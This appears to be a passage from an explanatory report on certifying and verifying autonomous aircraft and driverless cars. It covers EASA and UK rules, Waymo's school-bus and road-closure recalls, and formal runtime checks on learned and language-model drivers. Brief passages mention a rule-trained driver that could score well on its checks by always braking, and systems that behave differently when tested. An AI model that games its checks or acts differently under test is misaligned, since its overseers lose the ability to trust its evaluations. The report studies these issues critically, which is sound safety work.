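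The researchers suggest starting the detailed requirements with the way people qualify for the job. If a pilot needs a licence, the licence requirements indicate what the software should be able to do. This is a sensible place to start, but a pilot's exam only samples what the candidate knows, and examiners can rely on the candidate's common sense for the rest. Software has no common sense, so the Executive's designers had to specify that it should stop pursuing a completed mission. A list of requirements for software therefore has to be much longer than the exam it comes from, although a model checker can test each requirement far more thoroughly than an examiner could.

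### Europe's rules for AI in late 2026

EASA classifies aviation AI by how it shares work with people.

| EASA level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision |
| 1 | Assists a person |
| 2 | Works with a person, who oversees its automatic decisions or actions |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time |

With a remote pilot supervising it, the Executive would probably be at level 2. If it flew alone, it would be at level 3.

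EASA published its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI in November 2025. They cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics for levels 1 and 2. The agency's notice, reprinted in Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, limits the rules to systems that learn from data by supervised or unsupervised machine learning. A later extension is meant to cover knowledge-based systems (which work from explicit facts and rules), reinforcement learning, generative AI and hybrids.

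Comments closed in March 2026. As of September, EASA had not published its responses, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal would apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

EASA covers hand-written decision logic in a separate document, the third issue of its concept paper on AI. The draft, which EASA (2026) opened for comment in June 2026, adds symbolic AI, reinforcement learning and level 3 systems, including operations with no human user present. An agent program made of explicit beliefs and plans would probably count as symbolic AI. The concept paper is guidance, though, and EASA calls the draft a "vector of exploration" for the aviation community rather than a settled position.

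EASA's reasons for treating learned systems specially mostly don't apply to an agent program. EASA says that a learned system's performance depends heavily on its data, and that engineers may not be able to specify its behaviour fully by breaking requirements down into smaller ones, as they do for conventional software. In an agent program, an engineer can trace the requirement for taxi clearance to the guard on one Gwendolen plan. A manufacturer could therefore argue that the Executive is ordinary software and belongs under DO-178C. That would avoid the new rules, but the regulator would have no guidance on whether the software's decisions are good enough to replace a pilot's.

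EASA's paper for Asian and Pacific authorities lists questions for regulators to ask applicants. The Executive's designers could answer some of these questions much better than others.

| Question, in short | What the Executive studies could answer |
|---|---|
| Where did the training data come from? | There is none |
| Does the evidence cover normal, abnormal and extreme conditions? | It covers many combinations of messages, but assumes accurate sensors |
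| Is the human role realistic when things go wrong? | They assume that a remote pilot can take over, but didn't study how |
| How will the operator detect unexpected behaviour in service? | The 2014 study has no system for this; later projects propose runtime monitors |

The agency adds that a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself, and it wants that person to have a workable role, with training, alerts and a way to recover. The Executive's assumed remote pilot is therefore a gap in the evidence rather than a safeguard.

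### The standard for machine learning

A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, an engineering standards body, has worked on AI since 2019. In SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), the committee reviewed how well existing standards fit machine learning. It concluded that they were inadequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems, according to Warwick's *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*.

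*Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) explains that machine learning derives a function from data, whereas conventional developers code it from requirements. Much of the tracing in DO-178C cannot be done without a requirement behind each part of the program. The paper's account of the difference is more accurate than EUROCAE's, which states on its *WG-114* committee web page that AI has "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" unlike other avionics software. That claim is too broad, because a trained network whose settings no longer change will usually give the same answer to the same input.

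The committee's answer is a new standard, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 at SAE. It covers systems "implemented with Machine Learning", so it would not apply to a purely hand-written agent. It could still apply to other parts of the same aircraft, because the agent's belief that another aircraft is approaching might come from a neural network that interprets camera images. The manufacturer would then need one kind of evidence for the network and another for the agent's decision.

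In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. A draft drew extensive comments from industry that summer, and EASA referred to it in its proposed rules. By its June 2026 annual report, EUROCAE had moved the target to the third quarter of that year.

Another EUROCAE group is writing a software standard for lower-risk aircraft that may suit small drones better. Drone makers often have little experience of certification and find DO-178C abstract. The group also argues that the present levels can demand more work than the risk justifies. It planned to open a draft for comment in 2026 and wants the standard to cover AI and off-the-shelf software too. A small drone with a short agent program would be a more realistic first candidate for the Liverpool method than an aircraft flying between airports.

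In the first version of its AI safety roadmap, from 2024, the FAA instead distinguishes systems that finish learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn afterwards. It also advises against treating AI as if it were a person, and keeps responsibility with the people who design and use it. This guidance fits poorly with the idea of a licence exam for software, but it does not undermine the Liverpool properties themselves, which a manufacturer can present as ordinary software requirements without mentioning pilots.

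### What manufacturers are bringing to EASA

Manufacturers don't have to wait for the new rules. In its 2023 roadmap, EASA said it was already applying its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements a regulator sets for design features that the ordinary rules don't cover. A manufacturer with a checked agent program could ask for the same treatment, and the regulator could then decide which properties and assumptions to accept for that aircraft.

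The AI in these projects does a different job from the Executive's. Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* is about a Swiss company whose software uses neural networks to interpret images from an aircraft's cameras, for tasks such as navigation and spotting other traffic. The software supplies the kind of information that is assumed in the Liverpool proofs.

A Spanish company, Kairós Aeroespacial, is developing FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit system that helps a crew organise information, compare options and notice what is uncertain. It was one of ten finalists, from 50 entries, in a competition EASA held in September 2026. Ryan quotes the company as saying that "the pilot remains the decision-maker", and the company says crews will be able to trace the system's reasoning. Neither company has to prove that its software follows the Rules of the Air, because a licensed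 pilot is still on board to follow them.

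## Road regulators and the record of driverless cars

Driverless cars already carry passengers, so road regulators can compare what a company promised with what its vehicles do. Most of the public evidence concerns Waymo, which is owned by Alphabet and operates in 15 American cities (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo reports that its cars crash much less often than human drivers, but they have repeatedly driven past stopped school buses and into closed lanes. Neither the American rules nor the planned British and United Nations rules require a formal proof that a car will obey traffic law.

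### Britain's self-driving test

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle passes the self-driving test if its makers intended it to travel autonomously and it can do so "safely and legally". A vehicle must therefore be able to obey traffic law to be approved, and the authorities can still enforce that law afterwards.

The Act requires the transport secretary to publish a statement of safety principles and to have "particular regard" to it when applying the test. The Department for Transport published a draft in June 2026 (*Automated vehicles*, 2026), and consultation on it closed on 9 September (CMS, *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*). The government expects the full framework by late 2027, according to a summary of Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026).

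The draft sets the standard at that of a "careful and competent" human driver. The department considers this higher than the standard of an average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. The first of the ten principles is to comply with traffic law and the Highway Code, including temporary restrictions such as those at roadworks. Others cover hazards, weather, predictable driving and instructions from the emergency services.

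The first principle doesn't distinguish the Code's MUST rules from its advice. This matters less than it did in Alves and colleagues' junction formulas, because a minister weighs the principles and doesn't have to reject a car for departing from one of them. The minister could therefore also accept a car that crosses a white line to avoid a child, although the draft has no ranking to determine when safety should come before a traffic rule.

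Some people who responded to the government wanted a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department decided against one. Britain has no self-driving vehicles in service at scale, so trials there would produce too little data to be statistically sound, and collision figures would be available only after the minister has decided. This makes evidence from before deployment more important. The department lists simulation, track tests and road tests, but doesn't mention formal proof.

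The draft focuses on behaviour that examiners can test. The British agencies responsible for driving tests and for vehicle approval have adapted driving examiners' framework into a set of competencies for automated vehicles, initially for companies that want to run commercial pilots. This is close to the licence exam for software that Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues proposed, and has the same weakness. The department left explainability out of the principles because it thinks other parts of the framework can handle it better. An agent program would therefore gain no direct credit for being readable, though it could make compliance easier to demonstrate.

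The Act also changes who is held responsible for a broken rule. A vehicle commits a traffic infraction if, while driving itself, it does something that would be an offence for a human driver. The authorities can then take action, including civil sanctions, against the company responsible for the vehicle. The department suggests that the regulator could use the safety principles when deciding whether to investigate an incident or impose a sanction.

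### Why the Highway Code is still written for people

The software company FiveAI called for something similar to researchers' designs for a Digital Highway Code, a "publicly-available, machine-readable and complete set" of traffic laws and driving conventions, according to Pinsent Masons. It wanted to know when a car may cross the centre line to pass an obstruction, when it may mount the pavement, and what it should do if traffic lights are broken.

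The official law reform bodies, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, consulted on working together to produce a digital code, and on whether automated cars should be able to mount the pavement, exceed speed limits within accepted tolerances or edge through pedestrians. They next proposed a forum where developers could raise problems and regulators could set out broad principles, according to PoliticsHome's *Law Commissions analysis of responses to automated vehicle consultation*. The Commissions also recommended a forum in their final report in January 2022. The government has not adopted a machine-readable Code, and its draft principles refer to the existing Code.

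One of the forum's jobs would be to help interpret "indeterminate terms" in legislation and the Code. These terms are the main obstacle to writing the rules in logic, because someone must first decide what a phrase like "safe gap" means. A forum could give these decisions some official standing without turning all 307 rules into formulas. Until it does, each company has to translate the rules itself, and two companies could both prove that their cars follow rule 171 while using different gaps.

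### The UN regulation and the American rules

The planned United Nations regulation would give countries a common way to approve automated driving systems. In June 2026 the department expected it to come into force in early 2027, if adopted. A maker would need a system for managing safety that includes monitoring vehicles in service. It would also need a safety case, a structured argument that supports each claim with evidence. Authorities would also evaluate the maker's simulation, track and road tests. Overall, an automated driving system would have to meet at least the standard of a "competent and careful human driver".

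The department's description of the regulation doesn't mention formal proof, but a proof could support one claim in a safety case. For example, a maker could show that the decision layer never orders the car into a junction while it believes someone is crossing. The maker would need other evidence that the belief is accurate.

The United States has no comparable federal approval for how an automated car drives. In July 2026 the Trump administration was developing safety requirements for automated driving, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). For now, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, mostly acts after a problem appears, by investigating vehicles and overseeing recalls. For Waymo, which owns its fleet, a recall usually means a software update.

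California requires a company to have a permit to run a commercial driverless service. Under the rules in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, the company must test its cars for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before applying. It must also prepare a safety case for the hardware, software and operations.

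Since 1 July 2026, Californian police have also had a procedure for a traffic violation by a car with no driver to ticket:

1. An officer who sees an alleged violation issues a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". Under Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 38752*, it must state the violation, date, time, place and number plate.
2. The company passes the notice to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within 72 hours.
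3. The company may dispute the notice, which creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, as the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code* makes clear.

The DMV can separately require a company to provide information about violations and risky behaviour, according to Inside Global Tech. It will often need this information because a roadside officer can see that a car ran a red light, but not whether its software failed to detect the light or detected it and continued. Philip Koopman, an American researcher on automated-vehicle safety, told ABC7 News in *Driverless cars can now get citations* that a ticket for several hundred dollars means little to a big company. He sees some validity in the argument that keeping a tally of citations is enough, but thinks what matters is what happens as a result.

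| Scheme | Main evidence | Formal proof |
|---|---|---|
| Britain (draft principles) | Simulation, track and road tests of behaviour | Not mentioned |
| UN regulation (planned) | Safety case, tests and monitoring in service | Not mentioned, but could support the safety case |
| California | Test mileage and a safety case | Not required, but could support the safety case |
| US federal regulator | Investigations and recalls | Not required, since there is no approval beforehand |

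### Waymo and the stopped school buses

In the United States, a school bus that stops for children flashes red lights and extends a stop sign. Other drivers generally have to stop and stay stopped. In Texas, this includes oncoming traffic on an undivided road. Drivers need little judgement to follow the rule once they have recognised the signals, so it is more like the rule on taxi clearance than the rules about safe gaps.

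On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street beside a stopped bus. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and past the extended stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's fleet was covering about two million miles a week at the time, and the regulator judged in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that the likelihood of earlier similar incidents was "high".

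Waymo found a fault that month and updated its cars between 5 and 17 November. On 10 December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. The published counts of violations differ because they cover different places and periods, and some overlap.

| Count | What it covers | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Citations that Waymo linked to the fault, 25 September to 14 November 2025 | Waymo's recall report to NHTSA |
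| 19 | Incidents that Austin's school district had documented by 20 November 2025 | The district's letter, cited in an NHTSA email |
| 23 | Incidents that the same district had documented by 23 January 2026 | Press report |
| 6 | Violations that Atlanta's public schools recorded | Press report |
| Not public | All the incidents that NHTSA identified | NHTSA filing |

The 12 citations are in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's own account. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, sent the email about the 19 incidents. The later Austin figure comes from Education Week (2026), and the Atlanta figure from Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

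Violations continued after the software change. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, lists incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, well after the update had reached every car by 17 November. Austin's school district had earlier complained of five incidents in November after Waymo said it had updated its software, according to KSL's *Probe reports Waymo self-driving cars illegally passed school buses 19 times*, but some of those cars may still have had the old version.

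NHTSA opened a new inquiry on 6 November 2026, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether Waymo's software fix was adequate. It reported that "a majority" of the school bus incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

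The fix may have made a difference even if a majority of the incidents came after it. About eight weeks passed between the first known incident and the end of the update, and about 50 more before the new inquiry. If there had been 20 incidents in the first period and 30 in the second, the weekly rate would have fallen from 2.5 to 0.6. Without the total number of incidents, nobody outside NHTSA and Waymo can calculate the actual rates. The absence of citations doesn't show whether the fix worked either, since the first incident that Waymo linked to the fault led to no citation.

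### Recognising the bus and deciding to pass it

According to Waymo's recall report, the autumn fault was in prediction and decision-making. The cars had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. A car that was yielding to a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the path. This behaviour appeared only after a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do.

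This is the kind of fault that model checking is good at finding. It resembles the one that Webster and colleagues planted in their 2011 aircraft agent, where two reasonable instructions conflicted when two alerts arrived together. A suitable property would be:

```
□( B bus_signalling ⇒ ¬ proceed )
```

The property to check is that a car that believes a school bus is signalling never drives on. With an implicit environment model, AJPF would test the combined beliefs that a bus is signalling and that the car is blocking it, even if the existing prediction software never produced both. It could therefore have reported the fault before the August release made it appear on the road. Waymo's engineers would first have needed a decision layer small and explicit enough to check, and someone would have had to think of this property.

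On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming school bus, according to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

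On this account, the immediate error was a person's misreading of the scene. The car decided correctly given the answer it accepted, so the property above would still hold. A camera on the bus revealed the problem, which a proof about the agent's beliefs could not have done. Engineers could use the incident to revise the environment model so that it includes wrong answers from the remote worker. They could then consider a stricter rule that keeps the car stationary whenever its own sensors still detect a stop arm. That rule would sometimes leave a car waiting beside a bus with a broken arm, which is presumably one reason to have remote workers. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

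The Atlanta incident is harder to classify because the car may have made a recognition error, a decision error, or both. Waymo told Insurance Journal (2025) that the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's angle of approach, which suggests a recognition error. But the car did stop at first, and Waymo's recall report dates the first known case of the decision fault to the same day, though it does not name the city.

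### Closed lanes and police signals

Waymo's cars had similar trouble with temporary changes to the road. In June 2026 the company recalled almost 4,000 vehicles after several drove into closed freeway zones in San Francisco and Phoenix. The software could not recognise construction zones and ramp closures on freeways, according to ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026).

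California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November after three of its cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101. The DMV cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective action, as well as an incident on Highway 280 in which a driver filmed a Waymo trying to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. Waymo said the Highway 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions.

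Later that month the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because of problems with closed freeway lanes and because cars did not stay stopped for police hand signals, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Britain's draft principles cover both situations, the first under roadworks and the second under instructions from the emergency services.

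| Behaviour | Where the failure lay, on public evidence |
|---|---|
| School buses, cases in the recall of December 2025 | Prediction and decision, according to Waymo |
| School bus in Atlanta, 22 September 2025 | Unknown; Waymo points to recognition |
| School bus in Austin, 12 January 2026 | Recognition, by a remote worker (preliminary) |
| Other school bus cases after the fix | Unknown; NHTSA is investigating |
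| Closed freeway zones, June 2026 | Recognition, reportedly |
| Closed lanes and police signals, November 2026 | Unknown |

Road closures are difficult to cover in a proof because they vary so much. An engineer can easily write a rule that a car must not enter a lane it has identified as closed, but it is harder to make the car recognise a closure from a line of cones, a parked truck or an officer's raised hand. Vehicles in service encounter arrangements that no engineer listed, and each becomes a test case only after a car has handled it wrongly on a public road.

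### Few crashes and frequent violations

There is substantial evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers. The Department for Transport cites peer-reviewed research by Waymo covering 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025. The fleet had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers, 92% fewer that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury. Waymo supplied the data for both, and the department warns that other companies' cars, or cars on British roads, may perform differently.

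Such results can coexist with repeated violations because most miles involve no school bus and most illegal passes hurt nobody. If the fleet kept driving two million miles a week, the 12 citations in autumn 2025 came from about 14 million miles, or one for every 1.2 million. At that rate, a 50,000-mile test like California's would have had about a 4% chance of producing at least one citation. If, for illustration, one illegal pass in 10,000 injured a child, Austin's 23 incidents would add 0.0023 expected injuries, far too few to affect the crash statistics.

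A car can also break the rule without hitting a child. Waymo's recall report emphasises that the sensors and software for detecting people kept working while its cars passed the buses, and that there were no collisions. This is relevant, but 12 passes are too few to show that passing is safe. Even if each pass had a 22% chance of ending in a collision, there would be about a 1 in 20 chance of 12 passes without one. NHTSA told Waymo in December 2025 that breaking school bus laws may increase the risk of a crash. The rule exists because children step out from behind buses, where a driver or sensor may not see them in time.

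A car can also crash while following the rules. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation, noting that the crash happened at drop-off time with a crossing guard and other children nearby. Whether a careful driver would have gone more slowly there is a matter of judgement, and can't be decided by checking the car's speed against the limit.

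Waymo also believed that, after the November update, its cars handled stopped school buses better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), and it refused the Austin district's request to suspend service around schools. The NTSB's account gives this belief some support, because five other vehicles passed the same bus on 12 January. But the British draft's standard is a careful and competent driver, who would have remained stopped. Waymo also estimated that all 3,067 recalled vehicles had the defect, whereas human lapses vary from driver to driver.

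Crash statistics also apply only to the software that was running when the cars drove those miles. The 56.7-million-mile study ended in January 2025, seven months before the release that led cars to drive past school buses, so even an excellent record could not have revealed a fault that had not yet appeared. Engineers could repeat a formal check of the decision layer on every release, but it could catch this fault only if they had included the school bus rule.

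## What carries over to learned drivers and pilots

A model checker can search a car's decisions only if they come from a small, explicit program. Many newer driving systems instead use a neural network, trained on examples of driving, that turns camera images or lists of nearby objects into steering and acceleration. These networks have no written plans that a person could read.

The Liverpool agents were easy to check because they had explicit plans and a small number of named, true-or-false beliefs.

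An agent with 12 yes-or-no inputs can receive 2¹², or 4,096, combinations, which a computer can easily try one by one. If each decision depends on the last five observations instead of only the latest, there are (2¹²)⁵ = 2⁶⁰ cases, or about 1.15 billion billion. At a million cases per second, a computer would need more than 36,000 years to try them all.

An agent program also responds to the past, but it avoids this growth because it doesn't keep its full history. If two histories leave it with the same beliefs, goals and intentions, the checker treats them as one state, as it did with the control tower's repeated refusals. The checker can't merge histories this way for a network that reads the last five camera frames, and each frame contains far more than 12 bits. Even a 100-by-100 image whose pixels are each either black or white has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions.

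| Part of the method | With a trained decision-maker |
|---|---|
| Rules as formulas | Still usable if they refer to movements and signals, but not if they refer to beliefs |
| Environment model | Still usable, usually as a simulator |
| Exhaustive search | Usable only for small networks |
| Reading the plans to find a fault | Lost |

Engineers can keep the neural network out of decisions, check its plans as it drives, verify the network itself, or have a language model write a program that they then check.

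### Leaving decisions to a checked program

In a 2021 talk, *Verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher recommended machine learning for recognising patterns and adapting, and symbolic agents for making decisions. In a self-driving car built this way, a neural network might detect someone on the crossing, and an agent program would decide to wait. Existing proofs about the agent program would still apply. Fisher argues that engineers cannot list every decision in advance when the surroundings are uncertain, so they need to verify why a system decides as it does.

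The design also gives the network a job that is easier to test. Testers can show it 10,000 labelled pictures and count the mistakes, but there is no similar set of correct answers for driving as a whole.

The main weakness is that the program acts on the network's mistakes. When Webster and colleagues gave their agent a 95% accurate sensor, it complied fully with the head-on rule in only about 87% of runs, although its decision rules were the same. If a camera network misses one stop sign in 1,000 and the car has no other source of information, the car will drive past that sign even if its decision program is perfect.

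An agent can sometimes detect that a sensor has failed. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a sensor that should report 20 times a second. If it reports only 10 times, the agent can report the fault to the operator and stop relying on the sensor. They acknowledge that it is often harder to detect reports that arrive on time but are wrong. Vision networks tend to fail this way because they return an answer for every image.

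The network can also give the program only those beliefs that the designers defined. If they included no belief for a police officer waving traffic through a red light, the program cannot take the officer into account, even if the camera recorded the gesture clearly.

### Correcting a planned path

Engineers can instead let a trained system propose a path, then check that path against formal rules before the car follows it. The check doesn't look inside the planner, so it works the same way for a neural network as for hand-written code.

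This work grew out of testing. A tool called LawBreaker uses Chinese traffic laws written as formulas with time limits, and searches for simulated scenes in which Baidu's driving software, Apollo, breaks them. A newer tool, described in *ROMAN* (2026), produced scenes with 56% more violations on average than LawBreaker's.

*REDriver* (2024) describes a system that uses LawBreaker's formulas to correct Apollo as it drives. The system calculates a margin for each planned path. The margin is zero or less if the path breaks the rule. With a speed limit of 90 kilometres per hour, for example, a path with a top speed of 85 has a margin of 5. If the margin falls below a chosen threshold, the system finds when this first happens. It then works out whether a change in speed, direction or position would help most, and makes that change. The check took less than 2.5 milliseconds on average.

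The researchers tested the system at three simulated junctions where Apollo was known to break the law on traffic lights. At two of them, violations fell from 60 to 1 and from 82 to 4 in 100 runs. Apollo's usual fault at those two was hesitating at a green light, so the correction mostly made the car move. At the third junction, violations fell only from 55 to 45. Traffic there was heavy, and Apollo's emergency stop command overrides any planned path, including a corrected one.

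These are the best results from 13 thresholds, and they depend heavily on the threshold chosen. At one junction the car passed 96 of 100 runs with a threshold of 0.9 but only 35 with 1.0, because the system started to change paths that were already legal. A manufacturer would have to show that one threshold works on every road.

*Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis* (2024) presents a method that keeps the start of a planned path and replaces the rest. The researchers tested it on 150 recorded scenes in which a driver in Germany had broken a rule. It found a legal alternative in 98.5% of cases involving safe distance and speed on motorways and 98.9% of those involving stop lines, but in only 75% of those involving priority at junctions. The method took 114 milliseconds on average. In some scenes, no legal path remained when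 the repair began, so a car would still need an emergency fallback.

The researchers also installed the method in a Volkswagen van whose planner ignored stop lines. The van stopped at the line and waited about 5 seconds, longer than the 3 the formula required, because the sensor software had slowed the computer. This is a single test of one rule, but it shows that such a check can run on a real vehicle.

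### A language model with a formal check

Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025), in *SanDRA*, applied the idea to a language model that chooses a car's actions. Each decision has five steps:

1. Software describes the road, the car and the nearby traffic in words.
2. The language model ranks three pairs of actions, such as "slow down" and "stay in lane".
3. The software translates the first pair into a temporal logic formula and adds formulas for the traffic rules.
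4. It calculates every position the car could reach over the next few seconds while satisfying the formulas and avoiding other traffic.
5. If there is always at least one such position, the car carries out the pair. If not, the software tries the next pair, and if all three fail, the car follows a fail-safe plan, such as braking to a stop.

The rules come from German law. A driver must keep a safe distance, must not brake abruptly without reason and must not exceed the speed limit.

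In one example, the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4o to "drive faster" as the car approached traffic lights at 7.7 metres per second. The model's first choice was to accelerate and move to the right-hand lane. The check rejected this because, 2.4 seconds later, the car would have no position left that avoided the vehicle in front. It rejected the second choice for a similar reason. The third choice, slowing down in the same lane, was physically safe. But the car was already too close to the vehicle ahead to restore a safe distance without braking abruptly. No action could satisfy both the rule on safe distance and the rule against abrupt braking, so the car used its fail-safe plan.

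Lin and colleagues then ran 30 simulations in each of three motorway settings. In dense traffic on four lanes, an earlier language-model driver called DiLu completed 53% of its runs without a crash, while their driver, with the full check, completed all of its runs. To isolate the effect of the traffic rules, they also ran their driver with a check for collisions only. The table shows that comparison and the results of the two path-correction studies.

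| Rules and setting | Violations without the rule check | Violations with it |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights, double-lined junction | 60% of runs | 1% |
| Traffic lights, single-direction junction | 82% of runs | 4% |
| Traffic lights, T-junction | 55% of runs | 45% |
| Motorway distance and speed, recorded drivers | All scenes, by selection | 1.5% |
| Stop lines, recorded drivers | All scenes, by selection | 1.1% |
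| Priority at junctions, recorded drivers | All scenes, by selection | 25% |
| Three German rules, language-model driver | 53% of time steps | 30% |

The last row is the least impressive, partly because the simulator often started the car so close to the one in front that it had to brake hard for several steps before it could comply. Fail-safe braking took up 27% of all steps, compared with 7% when the software checked only for collisions, and the car covered 70 metres instead of 89. On a real road, so much hard braking would put the drivers behind at risk.

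The guarantee also depends on how the software predicts other traffic. When the check assumed that other cars would do the most likely thing, one of the 30 runs in dense traffic still ended in a crash. There were no crashes when the check allowed for everything the other cars could do within assumed limits. The software received exact positions from the simulator, so the experiment did not test perception.

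The language model is also slow. GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds on average to answer, and a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 167 metres in that time. A much smaller model running on the researchers' own computer took 0.67 seconds, while the formal check took 0.033 seconds. Lin and colleagues also found that software could check all 12 pairs of actions, without any language model, in less time than the language model took to answer. The safety therefore comes from the check and the fail-safe plan, and the language model adds only a preference among the options that pass.

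### What a runtime check needs behind it

In his 2021 talk, Fisher criticised letting an autonomous system act freely while a monitor flags bad behaviour. Ferrando and colleagues found with their cruise-control agent that a warning alone doesn't stop the car. Lin and colleagues' design largely answers this objection because it checks each action in advance and has a safe alternative. Fisher was also concerned with knowing why a system acts. The design doesn't address this, because nobody can read GPT-4o's reasons for its ranking as they could read a Gwendolen plan.

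Some monitors try to warn of a violation before it happens. *ProbGuard* (2025) describes one that estimates the probability of a future violation, and applies it to LawBreaker's traffic laws. One of these laws requires a car to move off within a set time after a light turns green if nothing is in the way, and a monitor that waits until the time has run out can only record the violation.

Program checking also has a new use alongside a runtime check. The fallback has to work when everything else has failed, but both it and the code that decides when to switch to it can be simple. An engineer could write them as a small agent program and use AJPF to prove that the agent starts the fallback whenever it believes no proposed action has passed. That proof would still hold however often the trained planner changed.

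The Rules of the Road Advisor could provide a weaker check on any car, however opaque its software. Collenette and colleagues suggest that outsiders could compare a car's behaviour with the Advisor's recommendations without seeing the manufacturer's code. But they assume that the car reports its beliefs truthfully, and they point to Volkswagen's emissions scandal, in which cars behaved differently during tests. Examiners would therefore need their own sensors to establish what the car should have believed.

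### Training a driver on the rules

Formal rules can also help while a network is still learning. *TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) provides simulated tests for 34 traffic signs, each with a program that detects violations. In many of the tests, disobeying the sign would give the planner an advantage, for example because a forbidden road is the shortest way to the destination.

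Eight standard planners, which had no access to the rules, obeyed the sign and reached their destination in only 2.9% to 9.0% of cases. With explicit constraints added, such as hard braking before a stop line, the same planners succeeded in 64% to 80% of cases. Training a learned planner, PlanT-2, on successful drives from these constrained planners raised its success rate from 5.9% to 72.3%.

The trained version obeyed the sign in 96.6% of the 5,800 tests, though in 1,430 of those it failed to arrive. It obeyed least often, about 81% of the time, at pedestrian crossings and roundabouts, where the rule depends on what other people do. The planner received each sign as data and did not have to recognise it in an image. In a separate set of 580 tests, removing the sign's identity from that data reduced obedience from 90% to 29%, so a car that failed to recognise signs would lose most of the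 benefit.

*Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (Dagda, Asodia and colleagues, 2026) uses the Highway Code in a similar way. Its driver is a two-billion-parameter model that takes a camera image, the car's speed and a navigation instruction, and outputs throttle and steering. The model first learned to imitate an automated driver in a simulator. In a second stage, it tried four actions for each image. Software predicted where each action would take the car and scored the result against three formal checks, which covered safe speed (rule 125), following distance (rule 126) and giving way to pedestrians and cyclists (rules H1 and H2).

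The driver passed 97.6% of checks, up from 92.9%. The results for individual rules are more informative. The rates below are calculated from the paper's scores and count only images in which the rule applied.

| Check | Violations after imitation | Violations after training on the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Safe speed | 4% | 0% |
| Following distance | 12.7% | 10.1% |
| Giving way | 100% | 0% |

The imitating driver never slowed down when it had to give way, yet its overall pass rate was 92.9%, presumably because few images required it to give way. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) warns that in its own compliance scores, too, a rule that rarely applies scores high almost automatically. A high overall pass rate can therefore hide complete failure on the rule that matters most to a pedestrian.

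The zero for giving way also needs careful interpretation. An unverified second vision model detected whether a pedestrian was present, and the driver passed the check if it started to slow down. All three checks reward slowing and none rewards progress, so a car that always braked would do well. The best version of the driver braked more often and accelerated less than the others. The penalty for departing from the demonstrations limits this tendency, but the researchers tested the driver only on recorded images, so they couldn't see whether it would complete a journey.

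Dagda and colleagues also retrained the driver, leaving out each rule in turn. They conclude that each rule mainly affects the behaviour it describes, but their results for giving way don't fit this. Giving-way violations rose from zero to 6.1% without the giving-way rule, but also to 5.4% without the speed rule and 4.4% without the distance rule. Changing one requirement can apparently affect compliance with another. Editing a Gwendolen plan can do this too, but AJPF can then search for any resulting violations, whereas a retrained network needs a full set of new tests.

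### Proving properties of a network

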